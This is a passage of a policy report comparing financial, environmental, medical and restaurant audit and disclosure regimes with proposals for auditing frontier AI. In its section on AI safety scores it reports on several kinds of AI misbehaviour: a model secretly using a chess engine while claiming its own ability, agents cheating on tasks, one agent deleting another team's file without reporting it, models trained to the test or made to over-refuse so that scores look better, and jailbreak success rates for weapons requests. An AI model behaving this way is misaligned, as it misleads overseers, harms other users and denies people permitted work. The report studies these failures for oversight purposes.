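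Inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB mostly picks risky ones to inspect. Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB who brought confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and KPMG staff then improved the files for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

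### The Gujarat experiment

American reforms changed many things at once, so it is hard to say how much audits would improve if the client neither chose nor paid the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this directly in the Indian state of Gujarat in their 2013 study *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Factories chose and paid their auditors, often paying less than a proper set of measurements would have cost.

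The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and made several changes for the other 233 over two years:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover an honest audit.
- Engineers from technical colleges returned to a random fifth of the sites, usually within a few weeks, and repeated the measurements (a back-check).
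- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checkers.

The researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the legal limit, compared with about a fifth of the back-check readings. Many auditors had apparently made up plausible numbers without measuring anything.

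Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Those who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants where the pool paid them, so incentives explain the difference better than the auditors' character or skill. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

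In the inequality above, random assignment and central payment reduced the cost of honesty from $10 million to roughly nothing, while back-checks raised q. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because treated plants got all of them together. It also depended on a regulator that could punish plants for bad readings, a clear legal limit, and a quantity that two engineers could measure separately and expect to agree on. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

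### AI audits in Illinois, California and Washington

Supporters of AI audits often compare the auditors to accounting firms, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* does. Illinois has gone furthest with the yearly audit in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a related Californian bill, describes the Illinois audit. Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need. Their report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, and the Illinois Attorney General and emergency management agency can read it in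 full.

This is an audit of procedure. If a developer's framework promises that biologists will test each model and a committee will review the results before release, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place and the committee met. The developer could pass even if the tests were too easy or the framework let the committee approve a dangerous model, just as a badly run company can have accurate accounts. Even so, an auditor with inside access would easily find an omission like the one the Midas Project describes when it alleges that OpenAI never assigned the risk tiers it had promised.

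SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors mostly lack the kind of standards that accountants have, though California is trying to supply them. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Governor Newsom signed two laws that September. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 creates a framework for judging AI systems.

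Under the July version of SB 813, a new state commission would write a minimum standard for checking whether a system complies with state law and a stricter standard for systems that go well beyond what the law requires. Auditors with proven expertise could qualify as "independent verification organizations" and apply the stricter standard. The commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings, keep poor records or have conflicts of interest. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.

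That version did not require developers to hire auditors, and supporters described the framework as voluntary. California's legislators had earlier dropped audit requirements from SB 53 and from bills on companion chatbots and medical AI. The Chamber and other industry groups offered a reason in their letter opposing AB 1405, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the letter as evidence that the main obstacle was a lack of rules for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits. But few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them, so California may need to set a date for mandatory audits before many auditors join its registry.

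The federal government's version is a promise, made in a two-page accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This closely resembles what Sarbanes-Oxley imposed on company accounts, but the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors.

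The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, and the White House then published dates in a statement on X. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow review, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord is also unclear about what happens to a company that misses a date.

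### How the AI schemes compare with Gujarat

| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a rule |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Other engineers, at a random fifth of sites |
| American company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | PCAOB inspectors, for selected audits |
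| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Officials can read the report, but nobody has to repeat the work |
| California SB 813 (July version) and AB 1405 | Whoever wants the audit | The same client | Nobody routinely; the state can suspend an auditor |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's board committee receives the auditor's reports |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | A federal center reviews the results |

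None of the AI schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them centrally, and none requires a second team to repeat the first team's tests. The Illinois audit is closest to Gujarat's old system, although its auditors must sign their names and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, came closest to the PCAOB model. It would have required audits twice a year and let a federal center license auditors, review their findings, revoke their licenses and refer cases to the Attorney General.

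In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a policy framework that would require independent evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer they evaluate. It suggested that governments pay evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. Evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, question staff and publish a review of whether the company's conclusions are sound. They would have to protect trade secrets, but the company generally could not stop them from publishing criticism.

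A pool to pay auditors would be easy to set up for AI, since a levy on a few rich companies could fund it. Random assignment is harder because there are so few companies. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one plant had hundreds of others to work for. If three audit firms share six developers, each firm has two clients and would lose half its income if it lost one. An auditor might also hope for a job at one of the six. A regulator could assign auditors for fixed terms and forbid developers to dismiss them. This would protect auditors from losing the fee, though developers would still know who their auditors were.

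Back-checks would suit some AI audits better than others. A second team could rerun a sample of automated tests on the same version of a model, or reread a random selection of the logs in which a developer claims to have found no incidents. But two careful teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is, because results depend on how hard each team worked to draw out its abilities. Auditors also can't measure whether a company's safety culture is adequate the way they can measure emissions from a chimney. Regulators would do best to start with claims that a second team can confirm or refute.

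### Few auditors and limited access

Only a handful of organisations, such as the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, test frontier models with access that the public doesn't have. They have mostly evaluated how models behave, and few have audited a whole company. By comparison, the United States already had hundreds of thousands of licensed accountants when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley.

Auditors' access depends largely on what each developer will agree to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers offer more, they usually do so through private contracts, and they can influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. METR, for example, had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's communications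 and legal staff had to approve METR's report, whereas a financial auditor would have little credibility if its client could edit the opinion.

Brundage and colleagues want the amount of access to determine how much confidence an audit can claim. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
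| 2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take fewer of the company's statements on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels distinguish between kinds of access because "audit" can describe a week of testing through a public interface or months inside the company with access to staff, training records and computing logs. At the first level, an auditor might have to accept a developer's word that the model it tested is the one on sale, while at the fourth the auditor would need to prove it. For now, even a good AI audit can fail to detect lying by a determined developer, because the two highest levels need new technical methods, including ways to examine a model's weights without creating a chance to steal them.

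An AI audit also goes out of date much faster than an audit of last year's accounts, because a developer can change a model's instructions or safeguards overnight. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose thorough periodic reviews, extra checks after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring. Without such updates, a yearly audit like the one Illinois requires could describe a model that the company has already replaced.

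To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also recommends a body like the PCAOB with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, but it doesn't require central payment for the first two levels. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work from an audit requirement. Their interest doesn't justify rejecting the proposal, but it strengthens the case for the proposal's provision that government approve the standards.

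### An industry body under government supervision

Another way to pay for expertise is to let the industry regulate itself while a government agency oversees it. American stockbrokers work under this arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its roughly 3,000 member firms, writes rules for brokers, examines them and punishes violations. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

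Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body for AI developers. It argues that competition gives each developer a reason to cut testing, even if all would prefer that everyone did more. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. A body with power over every developer could require the same work from all of them, such as pre-release tests in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Industry fees would let it pay market salaries, which government agencies can't match. Each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency, and developers would lend staff to the committees that write audit rules.

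The obvious danger is capture, where the companies end up controlling the body that should regulate them. According to the proposal, every form of regulation faces this risk, including the current one. AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and a formal body would at least move some of that influence into a public process that includes officials and outsiders.

That reply is partly right, but the history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, suggests that capture deserves more weight. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed from published price data that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The association was supposed to police those dealers, but in 1996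 the SEC found that it had failed to do so and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association had to strengthen its independent oversight and spend $100 million on better enforcement.

Supervision eventually worked in that case, but only after outsiders found the problem in public data. An AI body would start with less protection because it would regulate only a few companies, each would have a representative on its board, and most of the evidence would be confidential. It would be safer if independent directors held a clear majority and the supervising agency could order its own back-checks without warning the members.

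## Published figures that let outsiders compare firms

The economists who caught the Nasdaq dealers did not need inside access, because the dealers' prices were public and in the same form. Comparable figures can put pressure on firms even when no law limits what they do. If a factory reports that it released 40 tonnes of a solvent last year, its neighbours can't tell whether that is a lot. If a similar factory nearby released 4 tonnes, the neighbours, the local newspaper and the company's own directors can ask the plant manager why the first factory released ten times as much.

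### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In August 1985, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. People near American chemical plants wanted to know what those plants released, but no national record existed. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

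Every year, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees must report on each listed chemical that they handle above a threshold amount. The list began with about 300 chemicals. After a phase-in period, the threshold was 25,000 pounds a year for chemicals a plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for those it uses in other ways, such as cleaning solvents. The plant reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how many it shipped elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes every plant's figures in a database. The law doesn't limit releases or require plants to measure them. A plant without monitoring data can submit a reasonable estimate, such as the amount of solvent it bought minus the amount left in its products and waste drums.

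The EPA published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989. James Hamilton (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with high figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures were published. That is a small sum for a large company, but Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Some managers acted before the figures were public. In June 1988, as the first reports were due, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992.

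The evidence on how neighbours respond is mixed. Early research found that house prices barely responded to the inventory, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA added more data.

### How much of the fall was real

Reported releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA gave the inventory much of the credit. But *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) pointed out that the existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies. Those can show that investors reacted, but not that disclosure made plants cleaner. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act also limited some of the same chemicals.

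Part of the decline came from plants that stopped reporting. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent a year and 8,000 pounds of it evaporate. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, about 7,800 pounds still evaporate, but the plant no longer has to report, so its entry disappears from the inventory. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts.

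Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors, which did not always show the large falls that plants had reported. They also examined the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, the share beginning with the digit d is roughly

log10(1 + 1/d)

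so about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. This pattern, called Benford's law, arises partly because a quantity has to double to get from 1 to 2 but grow by only a ninth to get from 9 to 10. People who guess or invent numbers rarely reproduce it. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings fitted the pattern and the plants' reports did not.

Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found that reporting of lead had improved, in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, and a more recent Benford test of the inventory found no sign of widespread error or manipulation. However, the test can't detect every kind of false report, because if every plant reported exactly half its true releases, the first digits would still follow Benford's law. The fall in releases was probably real but smaller than 40 percent, and nobody has established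 how much of it the inventory caused.

Pounds are also a crude measure of harm. A plant that replaces 1,000 pounds of benzene, which causes leukaemia, with 5,000 pounds of a much milder solvent appears five times worse. The EPA later developed scores that account for toxicity and how many people live nearby.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in January 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100 and issued a letter grade for its window, with an A for 90 or more. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, that an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5 percent, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent.

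The last result became one of the best-known findings about disclosure. *Full Disclosure* used Los Angeles as its model case, and nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant hygiene grades. Officials or commentators cited the result in 61 percent of the debates about adopting grades that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019).

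Ho and colleagues re-examined the result because they were planning a trial of grades around Seattle, and their calculations suggested that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. They reproduced the original finding using the same years, 1995 to 1999, then collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964. In the longer records, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. As the outbreak ended, cases also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

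| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which escaped the outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. As a check, Ho and colleagues ran the same model on the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The model produced reductions of 24 to 27 percent, the same range as for Los Angeles.

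Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's model, which used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. The model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Suppose food-borne admissions fell by 15 percent in Los Angeles and in the counties around it, while ulcer admissions stayed the same everywhere. Subtracting the neighbours' fall from the fall in Los Angeles would show no effect, but under the original model the 15 percent would have counted as an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect disappeared.

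Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply, but they agreed that the decline was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested, as one explanation, that the Los Angeles rule had also affected nearby counties. That is possible, but it is hard to see why grades would cut salmonella by 41 percent in Orange County in 1998 and by only 20 percent in Los Angeles County, which introduced them.

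The re-analysis doesn't prove that grades fail. It did not challenge the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and Ho and colleagues point out that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so even a better design could miss a substantial benefit. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho found that San Diego's inspectors had inflated their grades and that New York's scored inconsistently.

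### Surgeons who turned away sicker patients

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania soon did the same. New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992, which looked like a success for disclosure.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published surgical report cards, with those in other states. They found that the report cards led hospitals and surgeons to operate on healthier patients, while sicker patients had worse outcomes. They concluded that the policy did more harm than good, at least in its first years. In Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein's 1996 survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons, 63 percent said they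 had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die after surgery, and 10 very ill patients, of whom 20 percent die. On average 3.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses the very ill patients, the published death rate falls from 3.8 to 2 percent. But if 40 percent of the very ill die without surgery, total deaths among the 100 rise from 3.8 to 5.8. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures to remove this incentive, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see frailty that the formula leaves out.

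### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law gave investors no new facts.

Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the change, safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent relative to the other mines, though productivity also fell slightly. The most likely explanation is that investors who had never looked up a mine's record now saw it in a document they already read, and managers knew they would. A regulator may therefore be able to make an existing figure more effective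 by publishing it somewhere more prominent.

### Why AI safety scores are harder to compare

A kilogram of benzene is the same whoever weighs it, but the result of an AI safety test depends on the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use and the tester's effort. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess to show its "ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final answers. When Hoang added a one-paragraph definition of "your own ability", Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the definition apparently cut the cheating rate from 100 percent to zero.

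Guha and colleagues see this lack of agreed measures as a general obstacle to AI regulation. Experts define goals such as fairness in several ways, some of which conflict, so a model can improve on one measure by getting worse on another. Government agencies would also need enough technical skill to choose the right figures and verify them.

Another problem with tests for dangerous knowledge is deciding what to compare the model with. When Guha and colleagues checked a 2023 claim that chatbots could help students start a pandemic, they found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Today's models are far more capable, but a score for biological knowledge still means little unless the tester also measures what people can do without the model.

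Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, is probably the closest thing to a Toxics Release Inventory for AI behaviour. It scores what models do, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and publishes every result. The tracker has 17 tests and reports on 78 models. Two of the tests measure how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed, and another measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

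| Model | Chemical weapons: success per attempt | Biological weapons: success per attempt | Biological weapons: at least one success in 50 attempts | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% | 8.0% |

The 50-attempt column is this report's calculation, not Gray Swan's. It uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^50, where p is the success rate for one attempt, and assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Even so, it shows how much the results depend on the number of attempts the tester allows. On a single attempt, attacks succeed against Astra less than half as often as against Gemini 4 Neon, but an attacker who keeps trying might well succeed against either. A law that required developers to publish "the success rate of attacks" without fixing the number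 of attempts would produce figures that nobody could compare.

Small differences in the cheating scores may also mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Opus 5.5 clearly did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 percent, but not clearly better than Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also depends on the hazard being tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in web pages or files.

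Other testers define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it leaves a task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It used another AI model to search the records of its cybersecurity tests for such behaviour, and it treats the results as minimums because the search can miss cases. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Readers can't tell from this whether GPT-5.4 cheats more than Gemini 4 Neon, because the two testers used different tasks, rules and counting methods.

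Who runs the tests also matters. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite open questions about the field's methods and independence. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### Training to the measure

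If a score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way they can. The crudest way is to train a model on the test questions. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this, but that also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. A developer can still write similar questions and train on those. This gives the regulator what it wants if the model learns to behave well in general, but if the model learns only to recognise that kind of question, its score improves without it becoming any less dangerous.

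Developers could also improve their published figures by making models refuse too much, much as some surgeons turned away risky patients. A model that refuses almost every chemistry question will rarely help anyone make a weapon, but it will also be useless to a chemistry teacher. Publishing how often a model refuses harmless questions, alongside how often attacks succeed, would expose this. Developers can also run many tests and publish only the flattering results, a problem drug regulators know well.

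SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so two transparency reports can both comply without containing any numbers that readers could compare. To make the results comparable, a regulator would have to specify the test, the tools and instructions the model gets, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power, and then have an outsider run the test on every covered model. The regulator would also have to replace the questions regularly, keeping some old ones so that readers could follow changes over time.

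Some useful facts can already be reported in a fairly standard way, such as how many days outside evaluators had with a model before its release and whether they tested the version that went on sale. These facts are a weaker measure of danger than a good test would be, but developers would find them harder to manipulate, and a regulator could require them now. The mine-safety results suggest putting them in annual reports as well as on developers' websites, although OpenAI would be exempt from the annual-report requirement while it stays private.

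## How drug regulators stopped firms from reporting only good trials

A drug company can mislead doctors by publishing only its successful trials, even if it reports them accurately. Suppose it runs 20 independent trials of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the company publishes that trial and withholds the rest, every number in the article will be accurate and an auditor who checks it against the trial's records will find nothing wrong, but doctors who trust it will prescribe a useless drug.

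Selective reporting can also happen within a single trial. Researchers testing a heart drug might record several outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and chest pain. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes and choose the trial's main outcome after seeing the results, they will have a success to report about 40 percent of the time by chance alone.

### What journals left out about antidepressants

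To measure selective reporting, researchers need a list of trials that includes unpublished ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, has such a list. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application for approval and specify in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. They later submit the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

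*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with medical journal articles on the same drugs. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
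| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles reported 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 percent, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51 percent. The 11 articles that presented a failure as a success each highlighted a favourable result that was not the main outcome in the trial's plan. Nine of them left out the main result.

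Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the average difference in scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. The drugs still beat the placebo on average in the full data, but only modestly. The study could not determine how much of the gap came from companies withholding failed trials and how much from journals rejecting them.

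Selective reporting can also hide harm. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. The company settled the lawsuit for $2.5 million in 2004.

### Registration before the trial and results after it

Medical journals acted first. Since 2005, members of an international committee of journal editors have published a trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. The public registry entry names the trial's main outcome, so readers can see whether the article reports a different one. They can also see when a registered trial never produces an article.

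The journals' rule did not affect companies that were willing to leave results unpublished. A 2007 US law therefore required sponsors, the companies or universities responsible for trials, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended this duty to products that the FDA has not approved. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that results, good or bad, are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The earliest safety trials are exempt.

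Suppose a company registers a trial with "deaths within one year" as the main outcome and collects the last of that data in June 2025. It then has until June 2026 to publish the number of deaths. If it publishes an article about chest pain instead, anyone can look up the registry entry and ask why the article left out the deaths.

The website shows much less than the FDA sees. The public gets summary tables of who took part, how each group did on the registered outcomes, and what side effects they had. For a drug that a company wants to sell, the FDA gets the raw data and can redo the analysis. Readers can use the summaries to spot a missing trial or a switched outcome, but they can't check whether the company counted the deaths correctly. Turner's team could make its comparison only because the FDA's reviews had become available, and for the eight older drugs the team relied on paper copies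 that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

### Evidence that registration helped

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that large heart-disease trials funded by the US government showed benefits much less often after 2000. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so about half could have claimed success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

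The study is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. The registered trials are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin showed that comparisons with a placebo were about as common in both periods, but earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. In their data, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so many of those researchers probably registered trials that were already under way.

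In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47 percent), up from about a tenth for the older drugs. Journals still overstated the effect size, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10. Six of the negative trials were never published, and none of them has a registry number in the study's list. Every trial with a number was published, although two appeared with conclusions that contradicted the FDA's. Four drugs are a small sample, but these results are roughly what one would expect if registration makes it hard to hide a trial and somewhat easier to catch a misleading account of one.

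### Missing results and no fines

Sponsors have often ignored the duty to post results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law. Sponsors posted results on time for 41 percent of them, and for 64 percent by the end of the follow-up. Companies complied more often than universities, whose researchers gain little from writing up a treatment that failed.

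In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be required to report results had still posted none, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. An independent tracker estimates the share at 21.5 percent, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. TranspariMED, a campaign group, blames the discrepancy on the law's drafting, because officials have to study each trial's file to decide whether the law covers it.

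The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for reporting trial results late, or up to $3.65 million for a year's delay, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). By May 2026 it had not fined anyone. It had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. When a non-profit petitioned the FDA to impose fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

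Sponsors do seem to respond to individual notices. The enforcement table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists a response letter for all six formal notices sent from 2021 to 2024. But the agency sends them so rarely that sponsors have little to fear. Europe has a similar problem with a newer law. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study that found half of Europe's medicine trials were breaking it.

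The journals' rule worked much faster, though no government enforced it. Deborah Zarin and colleagues found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 percent between May and October 2005, as the editors' deadline passed. Journals could immediately see whether a trial had a registration number and reject the article if it didn't. The lesson for AI is that a disclosure duty is easier to enforce if somebody can refuse the firm something it wants. For example, a government department could refuse to consider buying any AI model that lacks a registered set of safety tests.

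### How AI developers can select their results

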